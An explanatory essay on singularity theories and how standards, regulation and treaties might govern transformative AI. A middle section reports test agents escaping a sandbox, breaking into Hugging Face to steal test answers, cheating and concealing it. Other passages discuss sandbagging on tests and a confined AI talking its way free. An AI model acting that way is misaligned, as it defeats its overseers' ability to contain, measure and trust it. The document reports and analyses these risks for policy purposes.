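# Governing the technological singularity: standards, regulation and international agreement for transformative AI

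## The singularity and the tools of regulation

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which people can no longer predict or control technological change. Writers on the subject usually expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it, either because AI systems begin to design better AI systems or because people join their minds to machines. For decades, the idea was discussed mostly by mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists. By the end of 2026, legislators, diplomats and company executives were also arguing about it, and about which rules, if any, could keep such a change under human control.

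### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the core argument in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

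Three years before that paper, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described the route in plainer terms. Engineers would first build a machine with no more potential intelligence than a small lizard. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times as much, and one to match the infant Newton only a little more than that. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Science would then develop "explosively", by which Good meant far faster than it ever had before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also made an early proposal for governing the result, which was that sooner or later there should be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

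Good's reasoning makes a first machine-designed improvement plausible, but it does not establish that improvements would keep growing, since each may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first improvement has size *g*, and each improvement makes possible another that is *r* times as large. The total gain is then *g* + *gr* + *gr*² and so on. If *r* is 0.5, the improvements shrink and the total never exceeds twice the first gain, but if *r* is 1.5, the tenth improvement is about 38 times the size of the first. The dispute is largely about *r*, and for a long time nobody had data on it. In a 2017 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 29% thought the intelligence-explosion argument likely to be broadly correct and 50% thought it unlikely. Those answers predate today's AI systems, and outside evaluators have since begun to measure how much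 AI speeds up AI research.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, popularized the word "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier used the word for accelerating technological progress in general. Vinge narrowed its meaning by treating superhuman intelligence as essential, because without it he expected only a glut of technical riches. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

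Vinge thought the singularity might come through AI, with computers becoming superhumanly intelligent on their own, or through networks and interfaces that make their users superhuman, which he called intelligence amplification. He also allowed for biological improvement of the brain. He thought amplification had already begun, since a PhD with a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and noted that a direct link into the brain carrying even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims. He considered amplification easier than AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He had hoped it would also be safer but came to doubt it, because amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite" and would carry an evolved taste for deadly competition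 that a machine built from scratch might lack.

Vinge was pessimistic about controlling AI. He argued that every advance in automation brings so much economic and military advantage that banning it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. He also distrusted confinement, because an AI that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would, given enough time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

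Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and Google researcher, puts people at the centre of the singularity. In *Reinventing humanity* he defined it as a future period of technological change so fast and far-reaching that it alters human life irreversibly, and in which people combine their brainpower with that of their computers. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book that made him the best-known advocate of the idea, he expected machines to match human intelligence within a quarter of a century and then far surpass it, with tiny robots in the body and brain helping to produce an "intimate merger". He dated the singularity to 2045, but according to Nautilus, his 2024 book put it some time in the 2040s. There he also distinguished his definition from the more common one, in which the singularity is the moment AI can direct its own growth. Fortune (2026) reported in September that he was joining Subsense,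 a start-up that wants to connect brains to computers using nanoparticles that people would snort.

These accounts conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, while Vinge holds that nothing after that arrival can be forecast. Regulators would also have to look in different places depending on which account is right. Good's explosion would start inside a company or laboratory that trains AI models. Kurzweil's merger, like Vinge's amplification, would come through implants and consumer devices, which in most countries are regulated by different agencies.

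### Five terms and one example

An *intelligence explosion*, in current usage, is a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI at a growing rate. *Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is AI doing the research that produces its own successors, whatever the rate; "full" RSI needs no human contribution. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, described the prospect to a US Senate subcommittee as putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs", as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). *Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The *technological singularity* is the broadest term and the hardest to observe, because it depends on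 what people can still predict and control.

In one hypothetical case, an AI system designs, trains and tests its own successor with no human help. The process runs for five rounds, and each gain is half the size of the one before. The final system is cheap and about as good as a competent professional at most office work. Within fifteen years, it has reorganised employment as thoroughly as steam power did.

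This scenario is full RSI, since no person contributed to the research, and it is transformative AI, given its effect on employment. It is not an intelligence explosion, because the gains shrank, and it is not superintelligence, because the best lawyers and engineers still do better work than the machine. It need not be a singularity either, since economists could chart the change and parliaments had time to respond. A law against full RSI would have applied from the first round, but a ban on superintelligence would never have applied, despite the upheaval.

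If each gain were instead larger than the last, the same system would be at the start of an intelligence explosion, which would likely produce superintelligence. Good derived the explosion from a machine that already surpassed people at everything, but the present concern requires only a machine that is good at AI research, which might exist well before one that is good at everything else.

People in the industry use "singularity", the broadest term, loosely. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, while describing one long exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. By Vinge's standard that is fast progress but not a singularity, which would also require superhuman minds and a future that people can no longer forecast.

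### "Super Intelligence" in US government documents

American official texts have added a further meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, across the executive branch. A system does not have to be more capable than ordinary AI to be called SI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order takes its definition from an existing statute on ordinary AI. That statute covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people.

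According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The deadline passed at the end of November, but Giella, writing on 6 December, still gives the borrowed definition.

The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents but not to statutes, so an agency's guidance and the law behind it may now use different names for the same thing. Agencies also mix the terms. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the twelve projects on one of its lists have "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to keep using that term too, except for models at or near the real threshold of superintelligence.

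The two meanings of superintelligence are easy to confuse. When Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence in the first week of December, he meant the hypothetical kind, but the federal definition covers even spam filters. The administration's Super Intelligence Task Force has issued guidance on corporate compliance, which concerns the AI that companies already use. Spelling is a fair clue to which meaning is intended, since the industry usually writes "superintelligence" and the federal government writes "Super Intelligence".

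### Standards, sandboxes, thresholds, licences, audits and treaties

A *technical standard* is an agreed specification or procedure, such as a fixed method for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Companies follow it by choice unless a law or a contract requires it. A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised scheme in which a firm tests a product under adjusted rules for a limited time. Firms choose whether to apply, and the conditions bind those that enter. (Software engineers use "sandbox" for something else, an isolated environment in which they run programs they do not trust.)

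A *threshold* is the measured level of computing power or capability at which a rule begins to apply. Reaching it triggers a legal duty if the rule is in a statute, but only a promise if the rule is in a company's voluntary policy.

A *licence* is official permission to do something that would be unlawful without it, so it is always binding. An *audit* is an examination of a company's systems or conduct against stated criteria, by people independent of the work they examine. A company can commission one voluntarily or be required to by law. A *treaty* is a written agreement between states. It is binding under international law on the states that consent to it, but each of them generally needs domestic legislation to apply it to companies.

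A measure signed by a president does not necessarily bind the industry. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that allows the federal government to examine the most advanced AI systems for national-security risks for up to a month before their public release, but Newsday reported that developers can decline to take part. The order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" binds only federal agencies. The accord that technology executives signed the same day, covered in Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), is not a statute either.

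### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to get the answers to the test. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it had relaxed the safeguards that normally stop them. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they got out and reached the internet.

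OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible and called the incident unprecedented. Security staff at both companies had noticed the activity, and Hugging Face had already begun to contain it when OpenAI got in touch. A week later OpenAI added that the models had also got into four accounts on other services during the incident and that it had shut down the more capable of the two models it had named.

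The known damage was small. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. The scale of the activity emerged later, when Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told the Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the break-in. By his account, they had worked out ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it.

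The disagreement over whether the agents "went rogue" is partly about what the term means. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the system had done what it was asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted "rogue" in the sense of behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but did not assume that the models had formed malicious goals. Painter's evidence of concealment, which came two months after both men spoke, does not fit easily with Woodward's milder interpretation.

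The incident involved neither RSI nor superintelligence. Woodward saw no wholly new method of attack, only persistence and skill in combining weaknesses. This is a problem for anyone who plans to study dangerous systems in confinement. Vinge's argument against confinement assumed a system a million times faster than the people confining it, but here containment failed against a much less capable one. The incident also shows a limit of the June order. The more capable model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check tied to public release would have missed it even if participation had been compulsory.

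The break-in gave Congress a concrete case, but the hearing soon moved beyond it. Hobbhahn told the senators that the leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law; the company says the suit has no merit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing law on negligence, product liability and unfair practices might cover some of what happened, but that relying on it would mean years of confusing case law. Criminal statutes fit less well because prosecutors must traditionally prove human intent. Liu reports that Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if it was not at fault, and warned them that they could not wait years for a finished system of AI governance.

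## Why regulation may be too slow for fast-moving AI

Ohm's warning to the senators belongs to an older argument about regulatory lag, the gap between the speed of a technology and the speed of the law. Applied to AI, the argument is that the capabilities of the best models may change greatly within months, while laws take years to pass and put into practice. On this view, rules written only after legislators have seen the harm will therefore come too late, since some of that harm may be irreversible.

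Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has long studied this gap, which he and others call the pacing problem. It leaves some activities under outdated rules and others under none. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, attribute part of the problem to the value lawmakers place on stability. People need to know what the law will be next year, so lawmakers often write a statute and then leave it alone for five or ten years.

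### The Collingridge dilemma

Regulating early to avoid this lag is also difficult, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980. When a technology is new, regulators know too little about its effects to write good rules. By the time they know enough, firms and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The public had never used the research prototype that broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could shut it down. Withdrawing a model that processes hospital records or bank payments would be much harder.

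Regulators may have a limited window for making good rules, after they understand a technology but before it becomes entrenched. If that window lasts two years, a law that takes nine months to make would arrive in time, but one that takes three years would not. If AI development and adoption both become four times as fast, the window shrinks to six months and both laws arrive too late.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the difficulty of regulating AI early, before its risks are well understood. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or might cause great harm by acting on its own, but it did not know what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them. Amodei feared that a detailed law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. The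 company therefore backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which focus on having developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents.

Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules, and worries that government action is at least a year behind the technology. His sequence of disclosure first and binding rules later is a reasonable answer to Collingridge, since disclosure produces the knowledge that the later rules need. It also suited developers, including Anthropic, because disclosing a test result is much less of a burden than having to pass the test.

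### The EU AI Act and a reasoning test

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a comprehensive law can take. The European Commission proposed the Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table includes the changes the EU made in July 2026 through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus.

| Date | Step | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | – |
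| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing | 6 years 7 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products | 7 years 3 months |

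Two of the five years between the Act's proposal and its enforcement came after it entered into force. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists further delays. Member states had until August 2025 to appoint their supervisory authorities, but about a year later the forum could name only eight that had notified the Commission of a contact point, three of them provisionally. A code of practice for general-purpose models, due in May 2025, appeared in July. The law firm CMS attributes the postponement of the high-risk rules to the slow appointment of authorities and to late technical standards and guidance.

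AI can advance much faster than legislation. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. People could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. This improvement took eight months, whereas the AI Act took nearly eight times as long to get from proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models.

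The comparison overstates the gap somewhat. Reasoning scores do not measure danger, and they start near zero because test designers deliberately choose problems that current models fail. Developers of new models also had legal duties from August 2025, although Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported at the time that the Commission could not penalise them for another year. Even so, legislators who describe current models in a bill should expect quite different ones by the time anyone can enforce it.

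The Hugging Face break-in happened shortly before the European Commission's AI Office gained its full powers of investigation and enforcement. Those powers took effect twelve days after OpenAI acknowledged responsibility, going by the date in *AI Act Update*, a summary by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

### The "normal technology" objection

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that fast progress in AI does not mean equally fast change in society. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their workers'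 jobs. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Where mistakes have serious consequences, testing slows adoption further. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

If this is right, faster improvement in models does not shrink Collingridge's window, because AI still becomes entrenched at the old pace and legislators have decades. Narayanan and Kapoor would use the time to build resilience, preparing society to limit harm and keep functioning when something goes wrong. Their measures include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and better AI tools for people who defend computer systems. They oppose licences for building powerful AI because licensing would concentrate the market in a few companies,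 where one flaw could affect everybody.

Their emphasis has since shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called advanced AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They therefore accept that models may change greatly within months. They still hold that society can change only as fast as people and organisations do, and they want to reform institutions as well as rely on them. They grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal.

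Kapoor and colleagues also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test it. In their first trials, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. These results are evidence against full recursive self-improvement for now, but weaker evidence against a large speed-up in AI research, because much of the work in an AI laboratory has checkable results, such as whether a program runs faster.

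A more serious difficulty is that harm can start before deployment. The 2025 essay locates AI's risks mainly in deployment, but the Hugging Face break-in began during a company's internal test. An intelligence explosion would also begin inside a laboratory, without hospitals or factories having to adopt anything first. Slow adoption gives regulators time to deal with faulty medical tools and perhaps job losses, but much less protection from a system that escapes during testing. The incident also supports the case for resilience, however, since Hugging Face's own staff were the first to contain the intruder.

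The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out the opposing view that AI will soon automate most AI research, quickly surpass the best humans and transform the world shortly afterwards. He thinks it would be wrong to dismiss this view, partly because some people who hold it have impressive forecasting records. He also notes that each of these claims is about both the direction of change and its speed. A legislator can accept the direction but doubt the speed, and the argument that regulation will be too slow depends on the speed.

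### How quickly law can act

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, wants governments to rely less on formal regulation of AI. Thierer (2023) argues in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that developers should generally be free to experiment without prior approval, because requiring proof of safety first deprives people of useful products and the lessons of trial and error. He calls a global regulator "unwise and unlikely to work" and pauses futile, because many countries would never hold back while their adversaries advance. He prefers "soft law", informal rules and professional norms that people can revise quickly, but accepts stricter precautions for a few uses, such as pervasive police facial recognition.

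Trial and error works well when people survive the errors and can correct them. Thierer's case is therefore strong for most AI products but weak for the irreversible harms that make slow regulation dangerous. Soft law also depends on companies' willingness to follow it, which is least reliable when a rule would make them give up a lead over their rivals.

Formal law can move faster than the AI Act's history suggests, especially when a regulator already has the power it needs. In May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered the same afternoon, in a "flash crash" in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. About five weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved new circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share after a sharp move. In March 2019, the US aviation regulator used an emergency order to ground the Boeing 737 MAX three days after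 one crashed in Ethiopia. But that was the model's second crash in five months, and the two had killed 346 people. Emergency powers let regulators act sooner after a warning, but they don't prevent a first accident that nobody foresaw.

Legislatures can also delegate, by setting the aim in a statute and letting an agency fill in the details and update them without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and lets the Commission change that number as technology advances. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object to a change, which they can extend by another three. Three to six months is quick by legislative standards, but it is still a large part of the eight months in which ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to 70%.

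General liability needs no preparation, because negligence law already covers technologies that nobody had imagined when judges developed it. *AI as Normal Technology* draws on work by Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who rate liability above advance risk analysis for AI but note that victims may struggle to prove what caused their injury. Under the strict liability that Ohm suggests, victims would not need to prove fault, but they would still have to prove cause. Liability also deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose, so it offers little protection against a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed that amount.

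Even ordinary legislation is sometimes quick. The EU passed the AI Omnibus within about nine months of its proposal, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The fixed deadline evidently helped, and so did the content, since industry resists the postponement of duties less than the creation of new ones. But the omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the omnibus.

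Large new statutes take years to pass, but amendments, delegated rules and emergency orders often do not. Regulatory delay is most dangerous where no agency yet has authority and the first serious harm might be irreversible.

### Adaptive governance

Acting early in those cases raises Collingridge's other problem, that the rules may lock in the wrong target. The AI Act nearly made this mistake. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use, so hiring software faced stricter rules than a spam filter. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they have no single intended use. Legislators added provisions for them partway through the negotiations, which Reuel and Undheim point out was possible only because the bill was still open. Had these models become popular after the Act passed, it might have been largely ineffective at regulating them.

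Reuel and Undheim propose adaptive governance, an idea from environmental policy, as a remedy. Governments set binding minimum standards based on current knowledge and build in ways to revise them as they learn. They criticise the AI Act for having no way to update its computing threshold, but Article 51 gives the Commission the power to do so.

A *review date* requires officials to re-examine a rule at set times. In May 2026, the Commission published its first review of the AI Act's prohibitions and high-risk list and identified a possible gap in the rules for systems that generate abusive sexual images. The omnibus then closed that gap. However, EU negotiators reached political agreement on the omnibus in the same month, so the review may have confirmed the change more than it caused it.

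A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This limits the damage from a badly aimed rule, but legislatures can start renewing rules out of habit. Congress set several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then extended them repeatedly until they lapsed in 2020. A divided legislature might also let a useful AI safety rule expire.

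An *event-triggered rule* is enacted in advance but takes effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a statute could require outside testing of all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, once a government laboratory confirms that one of them can break into well-defended networks unaided. This removes the legislature's delay when it matters most, but it makes the law depend on the measurement. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to steal the answers to a test, so their score would not have shown what they could do without cheating. A model that deliberately did badly on a test might never trigger the rule.

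Flexible regulation also has drawbacks. Reuel and Undheim list regulatory uncertainty and capture, in which companies come to steer the agency meant to oversee them. Frequent revision increases both risks, because each revision is another chance to lobby and large companies can afford to take part in them all. An agency also needs staff and working tests before it can use any trigger. According to the newsletter Transformer, most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft before the US Congress, would take 18 months to start. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores took less than half that time.

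## Whether to stop, slow or steer development

How quickly governments must act depends on what they want to achieve. They could try to stop or delay the development of a dangerous technology, change the order in which inventions arrive, or let companies build the technology under safeguards. People proposed most of these aims before today's AI systems existed, and they often had nanotechnology or engineered diseases in mind as much as AI.

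### Relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. He feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics more than earlier weapons technologies because their products might copy themselves and because companies were developing them for profit. He expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030. He proposed *relinquishment*, limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

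Joy reached this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. He thought colonising space would abandon most people, and the dangers might follow the colonists. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested protective nanomachines that would work as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought they might attack the biosphere itself. That left giving the technology up, and he cited the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons as a precedent. The country had reasoned that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily. An advanced AI model is likewise very expensive to train but easy to copy once stolen.

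The biological weapons precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and then ran a large secret weapons programme for about two decades. Joy acknowledged that verification becomes harder as forbidden work comes to resemble legitimate work, and that commercial technologies would need inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets.

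Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted the dangers but considered it untenable to abandon a whole field such as nanotechnology, because it grows out of a trend towards miniaturisation that many unrelated projects pursue. He argued that abandoning broad fields would also deny treatment to cancer patients and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. He supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, which forbids only specific dangerous designs. Examples included banning machines that can reproduce in the natural environment and requiring each replicator to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so that operators could stop it from multiplying.

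The futurist Max More was harsher in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, calling relinquishment a utopian fantasy that would become a "frightening dystopia" once governments enforced it. He pointed out that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. But that failure was only partial, since just nine states have them.

### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, doubted that governments could enforce even Kurzweil's narrow version, because regulators were too slow. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he proposed giving the job to an AI, an idea he developed in a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. The AI Nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. Its builders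 would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose. It would work to end disease and scarcity, block technologies that threatened its mission, and hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel's argument has four factual premises: nobody can halt technological progress, small groups can do more and more damage with fewer resources, people are becoming less able to monitor such groups, and a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good singularity. He also judges a permanent brake on technology to be undesirable, which is why the Nanny's term has to end.

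The premise about difficulty is the most doubtful. According to the encyclopedia entry *nanny ai*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems involved in making any superhuman AI safe. Goertzel's partial answer was that an AI's goals are easier to keep stable if the AI may not redesign itself. But its builders would still have to specify the right goals. He called this a tough problem without a perfect solution, and a mistake could last two centuries.

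Goertzel also conceded that somebody would have to install the Nanny, either by imposing it on everyone else or through much closer cooperation between the great powers. Governments that cooperated that closely might be able to enforce a delay themselves. A more modest use of the idea would have AI systems check compliance with an agreement and report only violations, so that inspectors would not learn a country's secrets.

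### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a little cheating does little harm, but a single breach of a ban on a self-replicating weapon could be fatal.

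Governments can still influence how fast different technologies develop. Bostrom therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For example, vaccines should come before engineered diseases. He included superintelligence among the technologies to develop early. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually and that it could help them with other risks, while developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

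It is often hard to tell which technologies to speed up. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. They noted that better communication networks might give a hostile AI more machines to attack, or might be more resilient. Some people wanted to delay AGI until philosophers and engineers knew how to make it safe. Others wanted to build it early, while computers were slow enough to keep progress gradual. Safety research can also speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. Training models on human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety, helped turn language models into popular products.

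### Building under safeguards

The aim closest to current industry practice is to keep building AI but attach conditions, such as testing a model before release and holding it back if the results are bad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back.

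In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research and development (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). By September, he thought safeguards were no longer enough at the current speed of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked the industry to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up, although he expected that progress would "still seem fast".

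Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, agreed that a commercial race makes matters worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and observed that Amodei's company was winning the race. A slowdown that companies design may well protect whoever is ahead. This is a strong objection to voluntary pacing, but a weaker one to mandatory tests, as long as the government writes them and decides who passes.

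### Proposals from before large language models

In December 2014, Sotala and Yampolskiy published a survey that sorted the proposals for action by society into five groups and gave their view on each.

| Proposal | Example | Verdict in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Wait, because AGI is remote | Requires unjustified confidence |
| Integrate AI into society | Laws that both people and AIs have reason to uphold | Needs safe AIs and gradual progress |
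| Regulate research | Review boards for risky projects | Supported, but the best method is unclear |
| Enhance people | Copy human minds onto computers | Might buy time |
| Relinquish the technology | Outlaw AGI or restrict computer chips | Not viable |

The survey already included several ideas that are now before legislatures. One was a treaty requiring states to regulate or temporarily prohibit a line of research once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern". Another was a federal board that could forbid projects posing an undue risk to human survival. The survey also discusses using review boards and public funding for differential technological development. It treats the AI Nanny as an approach to AI design and concludes that the idea is promising but may not work.

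Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishment mainly because they knew of no general-purpose technology that humanity had given up for good. The writer Bill McKibben had offered examples, including Japan's renunciation of firearms in the 1600s and the Western bans on the pesticide DDT. But Japan later rearmed, and DDT had reasonable substitutes, while AGI probably has none.

That verdict has held up less well than a suggestion in the survey from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who noted that progress in computing depended on a few expensive chip factories, which nobody could build in secret and governments could easily regulate. Bostrom's doubts about bans applied particularly to technologies that need no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. The most advanced AI now needs scarce chips and enormous data centres, so his argument against bans is weaker for AI than for the nanomachines he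 had in mind.

### The case for prohibition

Advocates of a ban rely heavily on this dependence on hardware. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, have both set out the case. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, gives most of the steps, and Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, adds detail on how a ban would work. Together their argument runs as follows:

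1. Leading companies are trying to build superintelligence, which could act by itself and overpower a country's security forces.
2. Nobody knows how to keep such a system under control, and AI capabilities are growing faster than the research on controlling them.
3. Losing control could lead to human extinction.
4. Even if one developer solved the problem, another could go ahead without the solution, and a ban in one country would only move the work elsewhere.
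5. Governments can enforce an international ban, because advanced AI depends on traceable chips and data centres.
6. This will become harder as algorithms improve and hardware shrinks, so governments should act now.

The claim about companies' intentions is easy to support, since Miotti quotes Altman describing OpenAI as a superintelligence research company. The claim about control is partly a forecast. Miotti cites Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that developers can lose control of systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Neither proves that the problem will remain unsolved. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the extinction claim rests on theory and on warnings from scientists and company heads. A ban could still be justified without certainty if the risk is substantial and the ban would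 reduce it.

On enforcement, Miotti points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. Aguirre adds that manufacturers could build controls into the chips. A chip might do only a licensed amount of computation and then stop until a regulator renewed its permission. Chips already in use might lack such controls. The idea resembles the central server that Kurzweil wanted for replicating machines.

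The last two steps also conflict, because a ban that works through hardware will weaken every year if better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed. Governments would then have to monitor ever smaller computers or restrict research on algorithms, which would bring back the intrusion that worried Joy. A ban may therefore be better at delaying superintelligence than at preventing it permanently.

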